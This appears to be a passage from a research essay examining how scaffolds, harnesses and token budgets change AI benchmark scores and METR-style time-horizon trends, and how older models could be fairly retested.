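SWE-bench Verified takes its software issues from SWE-bench, which checks each repair with tests that the model cannot see. SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with one called CodeR. The early scaffold pasted files that seemed relevant into the prompt, and GPT-4 had to write the repair without running anything. CodeR split the work among several agents that could search the project and test their changes.

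This gain of almost 26 points is far larger than the 8 points METR got from scaffolding. The starting points may explain much of the difference. METR's simplest scaffold already let GPT-4 run commands and read the results, whereas on SWE-bench Lite, adding that ability was part of the improvement. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks.

OpenAI had also picked the worst and best scaffolds on a public leaderboard, so the gap between them was as wide as possible. Developers could study the test's issues while they improved their scaffolds, and some later scaffolds may have fitted this test too closely.

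A better scaffold could not fix faulty tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench issues, and rejected 68.3% of them under a deliberately strict rule. In one rejected issue, the hidden test required a warning with an exact wording that was not given in the issue. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues selected after the check. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

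SWE-bench Verified replaced SWE-bench Lite as the main version of the benchmark. In July 2025 the SWE-bench maintainers announced that a 100-line Python scaffold had scored 65% on Verified. Newer models were available by then, so the result is weak evidence of how much such a short scaffold would have helped GPT-4.

### GPT-4o and thousands of programs

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 5% of a semi-private set and 9% of a public set when asked for the answer directly. In June 2024, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a search program around GPT-4o that solved 43% of the semi-private set and 42% of the public set.

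Greenblatt had GPT-4o write Python programs that might perform the transformation. His scaffold ran each program on the example pairs, where the correct output was known, and prompted GPT-4o to debug the most promising failures. It then took the programs that best fitted the examples and applied them to the new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubled.

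Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million would take between 15 and 16 doublings and add 42 points, or about 2.7 points per doubling. They concluded that a score for a search method means little unless it is reported with a compute budget.

It's also debatable how much of the 43% is due to GPT-4o. Programs that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, without a language model, had reached 40% on a private set of similar puzzles, so some puzzles can evidently be solved by any thorough search. GPT-4o still had to write useful programs in an ordinary programming language, but the 43% measures the model and the search together. The direct scores were also based on only one attempt, while the contest rules permit two.

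The cost is also uncertain. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) puts it at around $400 per puzzle. This is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard's limit of $10,000 per entry, which would have covered only 25 puzzles at that price.

OpenAI's o1-preview came out three months after Greenblatt's result and scored 18% on the semi-private set, up from GPT-4o's 5% with the same direct prompt. A plot of the highest score reported for each model at the time would instead have shown a fall from 43% to 18%, even though the newer model was better at these puzzles.

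Others have since achieved similar gains with different models. Later in 2024, Jeremy Berman used an evolving population of programs to reach 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 14% when it answered directly. Moghe and Chin raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on the public set from 15.5% to 67.25% with its reasoning mode switched off, at a cost of 62 cents per puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a search system scored 72.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%.

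### Where the large gains came from

The large gains mostly came from giving a model something it had lacked. Post-training made GPT-4 usable as an agent, and chain of thought let models work through a problem before answering. A scaffold that runs code lets the model see its mistakes. Sampling many answers helps a model that sometimes finds the right one but rarely on the first try.

Refinements to an existing method usually added less. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a set of refinements to how AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for programming contests, was fine-tuned and chose its answers had a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. Drawing a thousand times as many samples, with those refinements in place, gave a gain of more than 100. When Moghe and Chin removed parts of one of their scaffolds, the score fell by 5.75 points without the scratchpad for private reasoning, but by only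 0.75 without the step that revised failed programs.

Sampling on this scale requires a way to recognise a good answer, such as the example tests for AlphaCode and the example grids for Greenblatt. It is also expensive, so part of the apparent improvement in method comes from a bigger budget. With enough money, GPT-4o could have been used to write 2,048 programs per puzzle on the day it came out.

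Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques gives a much smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest, because techniques for the same task tend to fix some of the same failures. They had too little data to test this. For chain of thought and a verifier, multiplying the gains would give 9 × 26, equivalent to 234 times the training compute.

### Why the published gains run high

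Most of these results became public because a method worked. Few people write up a prompt that changed nothing, and a leaderboard shows each team's best entry rather than the scaffolds it abandoned. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers are also more likely to compare their technique with a larger model when the comparison looks good. Their own procedure also favors large gains, since for each benchmark they normally kept the pair of models with the highest gain.

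The choice of tasks also affects how much improvement a new method shows. Suzgun and colleagues filled BIG-Bench Hard with tasks on which models did badly under the old methods, which left plenty of room for a new method to help. A benchmark of tasks that models already did well would have shown a smaller improvement.

These cases show that an old score can be far too low, but their average would be a poor correction to apply to every old model. In the invented example, better methods doubled a 2023 model's time horizon. Someone who saw only the SWE-bench result might have expected a much bigger change, although a tenfold rise in the share of tasks solved doesn't correspond to any particular number of doublings in time horizon. Of these cases, METR's scaffold experiment comes closest to one that would have been published whatever it found, and its gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

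## Do old and new models gain equally from a better scaffold?

Re-testing one model is enough to correct a whole trend only if a better scaffold multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor. We can check this because several groups ran the same models in more than one scaffold in 2026. Most compared strong and weak models of similar age, so their results are only indirect evidence about old models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared older and newer models directly, but varied the token budget rather than the scaffold.

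### Five models in three scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. He predicted that they would, and registered the prediction before collecting data. GAIA's questions require a model to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest level, and 86 from Level 2, and planned three attempts per question for every model in every scaffold.

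The simplest scaffold was the ReAct loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The Level 2 results were:

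| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, best to worst | Gap if software errors count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 points | 20.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
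| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap, at 28 points. The prediction did hold among the Claude models at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace offers two explanations and says his data are not enough to choose between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve at Level 1, where it scored over 80% in every scaffold.

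The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one treats a software fault. Partway through the runs, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the testing software couldn't read. This spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Starace's corrected figures exclude these attempts. If they count as failures instead, the Opus gap halves to 14 points and Haiku, the weakest model, has the largest gap. But excluding them may overstate the planning scaffolds' performance. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier material from the context, which happens in long attempts, and long attempts were probably on harder questions. The true gap for Opus may lie between 14 and 28 points.

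The evidence against equal gains is stronger. Starace compared two regressions of log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The first assumes that a given scaffold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, which is a constant correction on a different scale. The second lets the amount differ between models, and it fitted far better, with p below 0.0001 however he handled the errors.

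Some of that difference may come from the tools. The ReAct runs had no text editor, and they used a web browser where the other two scaffolds used a search tool. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they make the cleanest comparison. Moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor cut Haiku's Level 2 score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, while the other three models changed by less than five. A tester who measured the effect on Gemini and applied it to Haiku would have corrected the score in the wrong direction.

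Starace had planned to run the models with their reasoning mode on, but switched it off to control costs. This may have made the gaps larger, because a scaffold that forces a model to plan could partly replace the reasoning it would otherwise do. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete, and all of the incomplete ones involve Claude models. The study shows that gains differ between models, but the five models came out within about a year of one another, which is too close together to tell whether gains change with age.

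### Uneven gains on a larger leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper?* (2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT, examined more models, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL records accuracy and cost for 18 models on benchmarks of coding, web browsing and scientific work. It typically runs models both in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the benchmark.

Their regression first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. But stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for price had already removed some of the difference between models. The scaffold effects also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds would have shown much larger gains over a baseline that couldn't call tools.

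The effect of changing scaffolds also varied between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own work consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. If one model beat another in the general scaffold, there was only about a 58% chance that it also did so in Open Deep Research, where 50% would mean that the first ranking didn't help predict the second. Across all the benchmarks, uniform and uneven gains were about equally common. A constant correction would therefore have worked tolerably for some changes of scaffold and badly for others, and a tester who re-ran only one model couldn't have told which changes it would work for.

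HAL's models have a range of release dates, but Gundlach and colleagues say there isn't enough data over time to support claims about how scaffolds have improved. They do suggest a reason why the gain from a better scaffold could depend on a model's generation. A developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, as Anthropic could with Claude and Claude Code. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but the group couldn't establish that joint training was the cause. If it was, an older model that never trained in such a scaffold would gain less from it.

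### Small effects in coding tests

METR found much smaller differences in February 2026, when it tested whether its own scaffolds held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so there was little sign that either was better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse for GPT-5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

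METR's plausible explanation is that people mostly use the commercial agents interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's tests run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, hadn't shown major improvements either. Those models span most of 2025, so this is some evidence that the effect stayed small over several releases.

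The best scaffold can still depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, and METR had used the better scaffold for each model as its baseline. A difference that seems small for one model can also matter when forecasting a trend. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit the Codex scaffold better, would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a doubling is equivalent to 131 days of progress at the rate METR measured for models since 2023.

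In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks in all three. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that 8-point difference runs from zero to 18 points, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as some of those on GAIA.

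Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had far more data. They repaired a benchmark of software issues, keeping 642 tasks, and ran three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
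| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Task difficulty and luck from run to run accounted for nearly all the variation in outcomes. The choice of model explained 2.65%, the choice of scaffold explained 0.29%, and the interaction between the two explained 0.36%. So scaffolds made little difference here, but more than half of that difference depended on the model.

The weakest model had the largest spread, the pattern Starace predicted for GAIA. But the scores are so close to 100% that comparing them in points is misleading. Between the worst scaffold and the best, Inkling's failure rate fell from 15.9% to 8.4% and Kimi K3's from 4.0% to 2.3%, so the two models gained about equally in proportion.

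### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on what the weaker scaffold lacks. On coding tasks, a scaffold helps most by letting the model run code and see the result, and the scaffolds in all three coding comparisons already did this. Further refinements had less to add. Similarly, METR's 2024 experiment found no significant gain from giving GPT-4 more elaborate scaffolds. On GAIA, the questions depend heavily on finding things online, but the ReAct baseline had no search tool. HAL's baseline was a general scaffold, and most of the specialist scaffolds outperformed it on their own benchmarks.

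Haiku had the same tools in planner-then-executor as in Planner-Actor-Rater, so missing tools can't explain why it did so badly in planner-then-executor. Starace's data don't establish the cause, but one possible reason is that planner-then-executor relies on a single plan, while Planner-Actor-Rater lets the model revise its plan after a failed attempt. Being able to revise matters more for a model that plans badly.

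Other scaffolds make up for a model's weaknesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a test in which a model has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission, and Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B received identical scores on one of the test's tasks. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, less than a point below Claude. When the models had to handle these steps themselves, and the scorer checked their records against the correct ones, scores ranged from zero for Qwen and Llama to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5. Both changes were necessary because the original scorer checked the format of the answer, not whether the records were right.

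Whether older or newer models gain more from a better scaffold depends on the scaffold. Scaffolds that do part of the job for the model help weak models most, while strong models gain most from scaffolds that require a good plan or careful use of a long history.

The answer also depends on whether a study measures accuracy or the tokens and money spent. In the test by Vats and Golev, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though part of that gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The effect on token use can also depend on the model. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold.

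A low token cap can turn a difference in token use into a difference in accuracy, because the scaffold that uses more tokens reaches the cap first. Two studies of the same scaffolds could then disagree only because they used different caps.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, both from its launch day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. Testing with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

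More reasoning didn't make up for the loss of memory. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had printed itself, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models run in that harness, Astra's lead is 55 points rather than 92.

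Sol had also gained from this kind of change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high scores for its models, but the result fits what happened with Astra.

Which model gained more depends on the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the tripling started from Sol's 7.8%, which would put its new score at about 23%. Astra, the newer model, would then have gained more in percentage points, 37 compared with about 16 for Sol. Sol would have gained more in proportion, because its score tripled while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. On the log-odds scale that Starace used, Astra gained far more, because its failure rate fell almost to zero. A claim that two models gained equally is therefore meaningless without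 a scale, which for a time-horizon trend is doublings.

### Do older models level off earlier?

A larger token budget gives a model more room to explore, notice mistakes and start again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the history on long runs. Older and newer models solved more tasks with larger budgets, but at the largest budgets the older models gained less while the newer ones kept improving. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

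AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how token budgets affect time horizons. At the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend on a logarithmic scale was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The larger budget therefore multiplied the horizons of newer models by more than those of older ones, so no single factor can convert one trend into the other.

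We can estimate how unequal the gains were. AISI had earlier found that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the 2.5-million-token limit, or about 2.6 times a year. If that rate held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would add about 1.5 doublings a year. Today's frontier model gains 2.8 doublings (a factor of 7) from the larger budget, so the frontier model of a year ago would have gained about 1.3 (a factor of 2.4). The estimate is rough because the 4.7-month figure comes from a longer period. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also well above that trend, so recent growth may have been faster and the older model's gain even smaller.

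This is partly because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person takes, on both AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The cap doesn't affect the score of a model that would have failed those tasks anyway, but it lowers the score of a model strong enough to finish them. No model completed one AISI task, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

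Older models don't level off earlier on every kind of task. On HealthBench, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested, old or new, stopped improving within the usual budget. In METR's comparison, raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. The advantage of newer models also holds only on average. AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

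The scaffold may also be part of the reason for an early plateau. McFadyen and colleagues note that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of the context can all make a score level off. AISI ran the models in the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, but it couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. None of these comparisons includes a model as old as GPT-4, let alone GPT-2, and most of the older models in AISI's tests are only months older than the newer ones.

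### Can one constant still correct a trend?

A constant correction is unsafe for a single model, because the same change of scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's. The problem is less serious for a trend across many models, where the errors partly cancel out if the gains are unrelated to release date. If the gains grow or shrink with release date, the errors bias the trend's slope.

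Suppose ten hypothetical models are evenly spaced over three years, and their true gains scatter around the average with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Correcting them all by the average adds a standard error of about 0.17 doublings a year to the slope. That is about 6% of METR's recent rate of 2.8 doublings a year, and it would shrink with more models. If the gain instead rises steadily, so that the newest model gains one doubling more than the oldest, the same correction leaves the slope wrong by a third of a doubling a year, or 12%. Adding more models over the same period doesn't reduce this error.

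The scaffold studies clearly show that gains vary between models, but not whether they depend on a model's age. A forecaster who has only a single constant correction could use it for a change of scaffold, provided that the forecast allows for this variation and for the possibility that gains rise or fall with model age. Statistical models that give each scaffold one additive term also assume that every AI model gains equally. On cyber tasks, the gain from a larger token budget appears to be greater for newer models, so a constant correction fails there.

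The AISI figures show how applying a constant factor fails. Suppose a year-old model has a score only at 2.5 million tokens and a new model has one at 50 million. The larger budget multiplies the new model's horizon by 7, but would have multiplied the old model's by only about 2.4. A forecaster who multiplies the old horizon by 7 therefore makes it almost three times too long, and finds 2.6 doublings over the year when the large-budget trend shows 4.1. Measuring the factor on the old model and applying it to the new one also gives 2.6 doublings. Any constant factor returns the slope of the small-budget trend, which the forecaster was trying to replace. To recover the large-budget slope, testers have to measure the gain on at least one old model and one new one.

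## What happens when older models are tested again?

METR's January 2026 update shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and included new tests of some older models. METR also did bridge runs on five models, testing each one under both the old and the new method. The results show how much of the change came from the method, and that such an effect is hard to measure precisely.

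### METR's re-measurement of January 2026

METR changed its tasks and, at the same time, switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had them. It left out the rest, some because their developers had withdrawn them, some because they needed a different way of calling tools, and some because they had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend.

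These are the old and new estimates for seven of the 14 models, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
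| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first GPT-4. The old estimates imply 4.7 doublings between the two models and the new estimates imply 5.9, which shortens the estimated doubling time from 188 days to 148. About half of the extra growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the other half from the higher estimate for GPT-5.

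METR's estimate for the March 2023 GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, but the new software can't explain the drop. According to a footnote in METR's post, METR ran this model on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before OpenAI withdrew it. The drop must therefore come from the changed tasks or random variation, which METR thinks caused most of the changes in its estimates.

Revising a task can change a model's horizon even if the model does as well as before. METR changed the content of 40 tasks and the human completion time of 26, changing both for 13 tasks. If a task that GPT-4 solves turns out to take people 5 minutes instead of 10, GPT-4's success counts as success on a shorter task, and its horizon falls.

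The GPT-4 versions may be especially sensitive to such changes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that includes GPT-4's horizon.

Results for new models depend more on long tasks, but METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Adding long tasks still made the results more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

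GPT-4's lower result when retested had little effect on the doubling time since 2019, which stayed at 196 days, because GPT-4 is near the middle of that trend. It had a large effect on the trend since 2023 because GPT-4 is at the start.

### The same models in two systems

These are the horizons from the bridge run in minutes, for five models on the old tasks and three of them on the new tasks:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
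|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 are the oldest and newest models in the table, released 560 days apart. Dividing those days by the number of doublings between the two models gives a doubling time for each system on the old tasks:

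Vivaria: log₂(289 / 9.2) = 4.97 doublings, and 560 / 4.97 ≈ 113 days

Inspect: log₂(270 / 6.0) = 5.49 doublings, and 560 / 5.49 ≈ 102 days

The 11-day difference may not be an effect of the software, even though the models, tasks and scoring were the same, because the intervals are very wide. In Vivaria, GPT-4o's interval runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 104 to 1,285 minutes. If the errors in these two estimates were independent, the 95% range around the 113 days would be roughly 80 to 195 days.

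That range overstates the uncertainty in comparing the two systems, because it mostly reflects METR's choice of tasks, and both systems used the same ones. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower a model's horizon in both Vivaria and Inspect. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria by comparing scores task by task, which removes this shared error. The effect came from small differences across many tasks. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three.

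Fitting a straight line to the horizons of all five models makes the result less dependent on GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. The doubling time is 122 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect. The move to Inspect raised newer models' horizons relative to older ones, by about half a doubling for each year between their release dates. This could still be luck, since with so few models a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in seven.

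Changing the tasks seems to have affected the doubling time more than changing the software. Between GPT-4o and o3, the doubling time was about 101 days on the old tasks in the old software, Vivaria. Changing only the software shortens it to 91 days, while changing only the tasks shortens it to about 79. The 79-day figure is uncertain by a couple of days because METR rounded the results on the new tasks to whole minutes.

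A bridge is also unreliable for models outside its range of dates. If we extended the five-model pattern back to 2019, Inspect would cut GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to well under half a second. There is no reason to believe this, because METR tested the very short tasks that determine GPT-2's horizon with a simple prompt, not with the agent scaffold that seems to have affected GPT-4o.

The two systems were also fairly similar. METR's comparison covers only one organisation's change of software, so it can't show how a model from 2023 would do with the best scaffolds of 2026.

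### Choosing what to run

Before re-testing older models, testers should decide what question they want to use the trend to answer. An as-released trend needs no new runs, while a best-method trend takes the most work because testers have to look for a good set-up for each model.

To learn how the method affects the trend, testers need to run both old and new models with both old and new methods, using the same tasks and scoring rules throughout. Choosing models released further apart makes the estimate more precise. METR's five models came out over about 18 months, and the difference between the slopes under the old and new methods has a standard error of about a quarter of a doubling per year. Five models spread over three years would halve this error if the results were equally scattered.

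Routine benchmark testing rarely produces data on older models. Meng and colleagues considered using the maths contests on MathArena, a site that tests models on new competitions. Testers evaluate the models available when each contest comes out, so the results for each 2025 contest covered at most two models released before September 2024.

### Giving each model the same effort

One model may have had more help than another, even in the same scaffold. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their list of scaffolds shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same basic scaffold as GPT-4. A reader who checked only that list would think the two models had received equal help.

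Testers should therefore decide in advance how much tuning each model gets, for instance by setting a number of working hours and trial runs. They should do this tuning on separate development tasks, as METR does. Recording the score after each round shows whether the tuning was enough. If an old model is still improving when the hours run out, its score is probably still well below what it could reach with more tuning.

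Equal hours of work on each model don't guarantee equal elicitation gaps. An engineer in 2026 has recent experience with recent models and ready-made tools that suit them. A week of work may achieve less with GPT-4, whose quirks few people still remember. Fine-tuning all the models on similar tasks before the test is another way to even out these differences.

AI systems could also do the tuning. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that build scaffolds for weaker ones, and suggests making this a standard benchmark. The builder would get a workspace, a weak target model, a fixed task and a validation set (examples for checking its progress). A re-test could use the same set-up, with one builder spending the same amount of time on each model, old or new.

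The builder may do part of the task itself by writing a scaffold that breaks the problem into easy steps or contains a strategy the weaker model would never have found. The old model's score then partly reflects the builder's ability. Testers could check for this by running the finished scaffold with a very weak model in place of the old one, or with no model at all. If the score hardly changes, it is weak evidence of the old model's ability.

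### Token budgets and failed runs

Testers also need to run each model at a range of token budgets. In the 2025 study, all the models did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below their limits. Testers can often get the whole range from one set of long runs by counting how many tasks the model had finished before each smaller cap. This works as long as the scaffold doesn't show the model its remaining budget, since a model may work differently when it is shown that few tokens are left.

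Then somebody has to read the failures. Kwa and colleagues sorted a random sample of failed runs from the November 2023 GPT-4 and from o1:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

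A better scaffold might prevent some of the failures in the top two rows, which contain 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32. It could warn a model that it has run the same command three times in a row, or require a check before it submits. The two models would probably need different fixes, since a warning about repeated commands could help GPT-4 a good deal but o1 hardly at all.

Kwa and colleagues treat the fall in repeated actions as real progress, because newer models recover from their mistakes. That is a fair reading of how the models behave without help. Testing both models the same way, with the warning about repeated actions switched on, would show how much of the newer model's lead comes from repeating itself less. GPT-4 might still fail to find the right answer after the warning stops a loop.

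Other failures are purely technical, and some affect newer models more. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audit their own earlier study, describes a program that set a deadline but no token limit. Models that reason at length before answering can miss such a deadline. In *CARE-MH* (2026), which re-ran benchmarks for mental-health uses of AI, some newer models used some of their allotted tokens for hidden reasoning. After the researchers raised the token limit, every model could answer.

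Testers should decide how to handle technical faults before comparing results, and apply the same rules to every model. Otherwise they may look harder for excuses when a model they favour fails. For example, if they re-run a new model after a server error, they should do the same for an old one.

Testers should publish both the old and new scores. METR did this in January and released the data for each set. Readers can then see which models' scores changed and refit the trend with or without those models. Testers should also report the exact model version, the scaffold, the token limits and the hours of tuning.

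### How much work a re-test takes

Testing four models with two methods each requires eight evaluations, each with about 1,000 runs if testers follow METR's procedure. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, so running all eight in a row would take at least two to four months. Tuning the four models as thoroughly as METR tuned o1 would add 8 to 12 engineer-weeks.

Computing cost is less of an obstacle for older models. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of the successful runs cost under a tenth of what a human engineer would have earned for the same task. Runs of recent models with budgets of tens of millions of tokens can cost far more. For GPT-4 or GPT-4o, though, staff time is probably a larger expense than computing, and METR says it already lacks the capacity to test every notable new model.

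A smaller re-test can still be useful. If testers can run only four evaluations, they should test one model from each end of the trend with both methods. A third model from the middle would add little information about the slope, but it would help them check whether the result at either end was a fluke.

### Models too old for the scaffold

The oldest models were not trained to call tools, so a modern scaffold would have to accept their commands as plain text and tolerate formatting mistakes. GPT-2's context window holds only 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, so the scaffold's instructions and one long error message could fill it.

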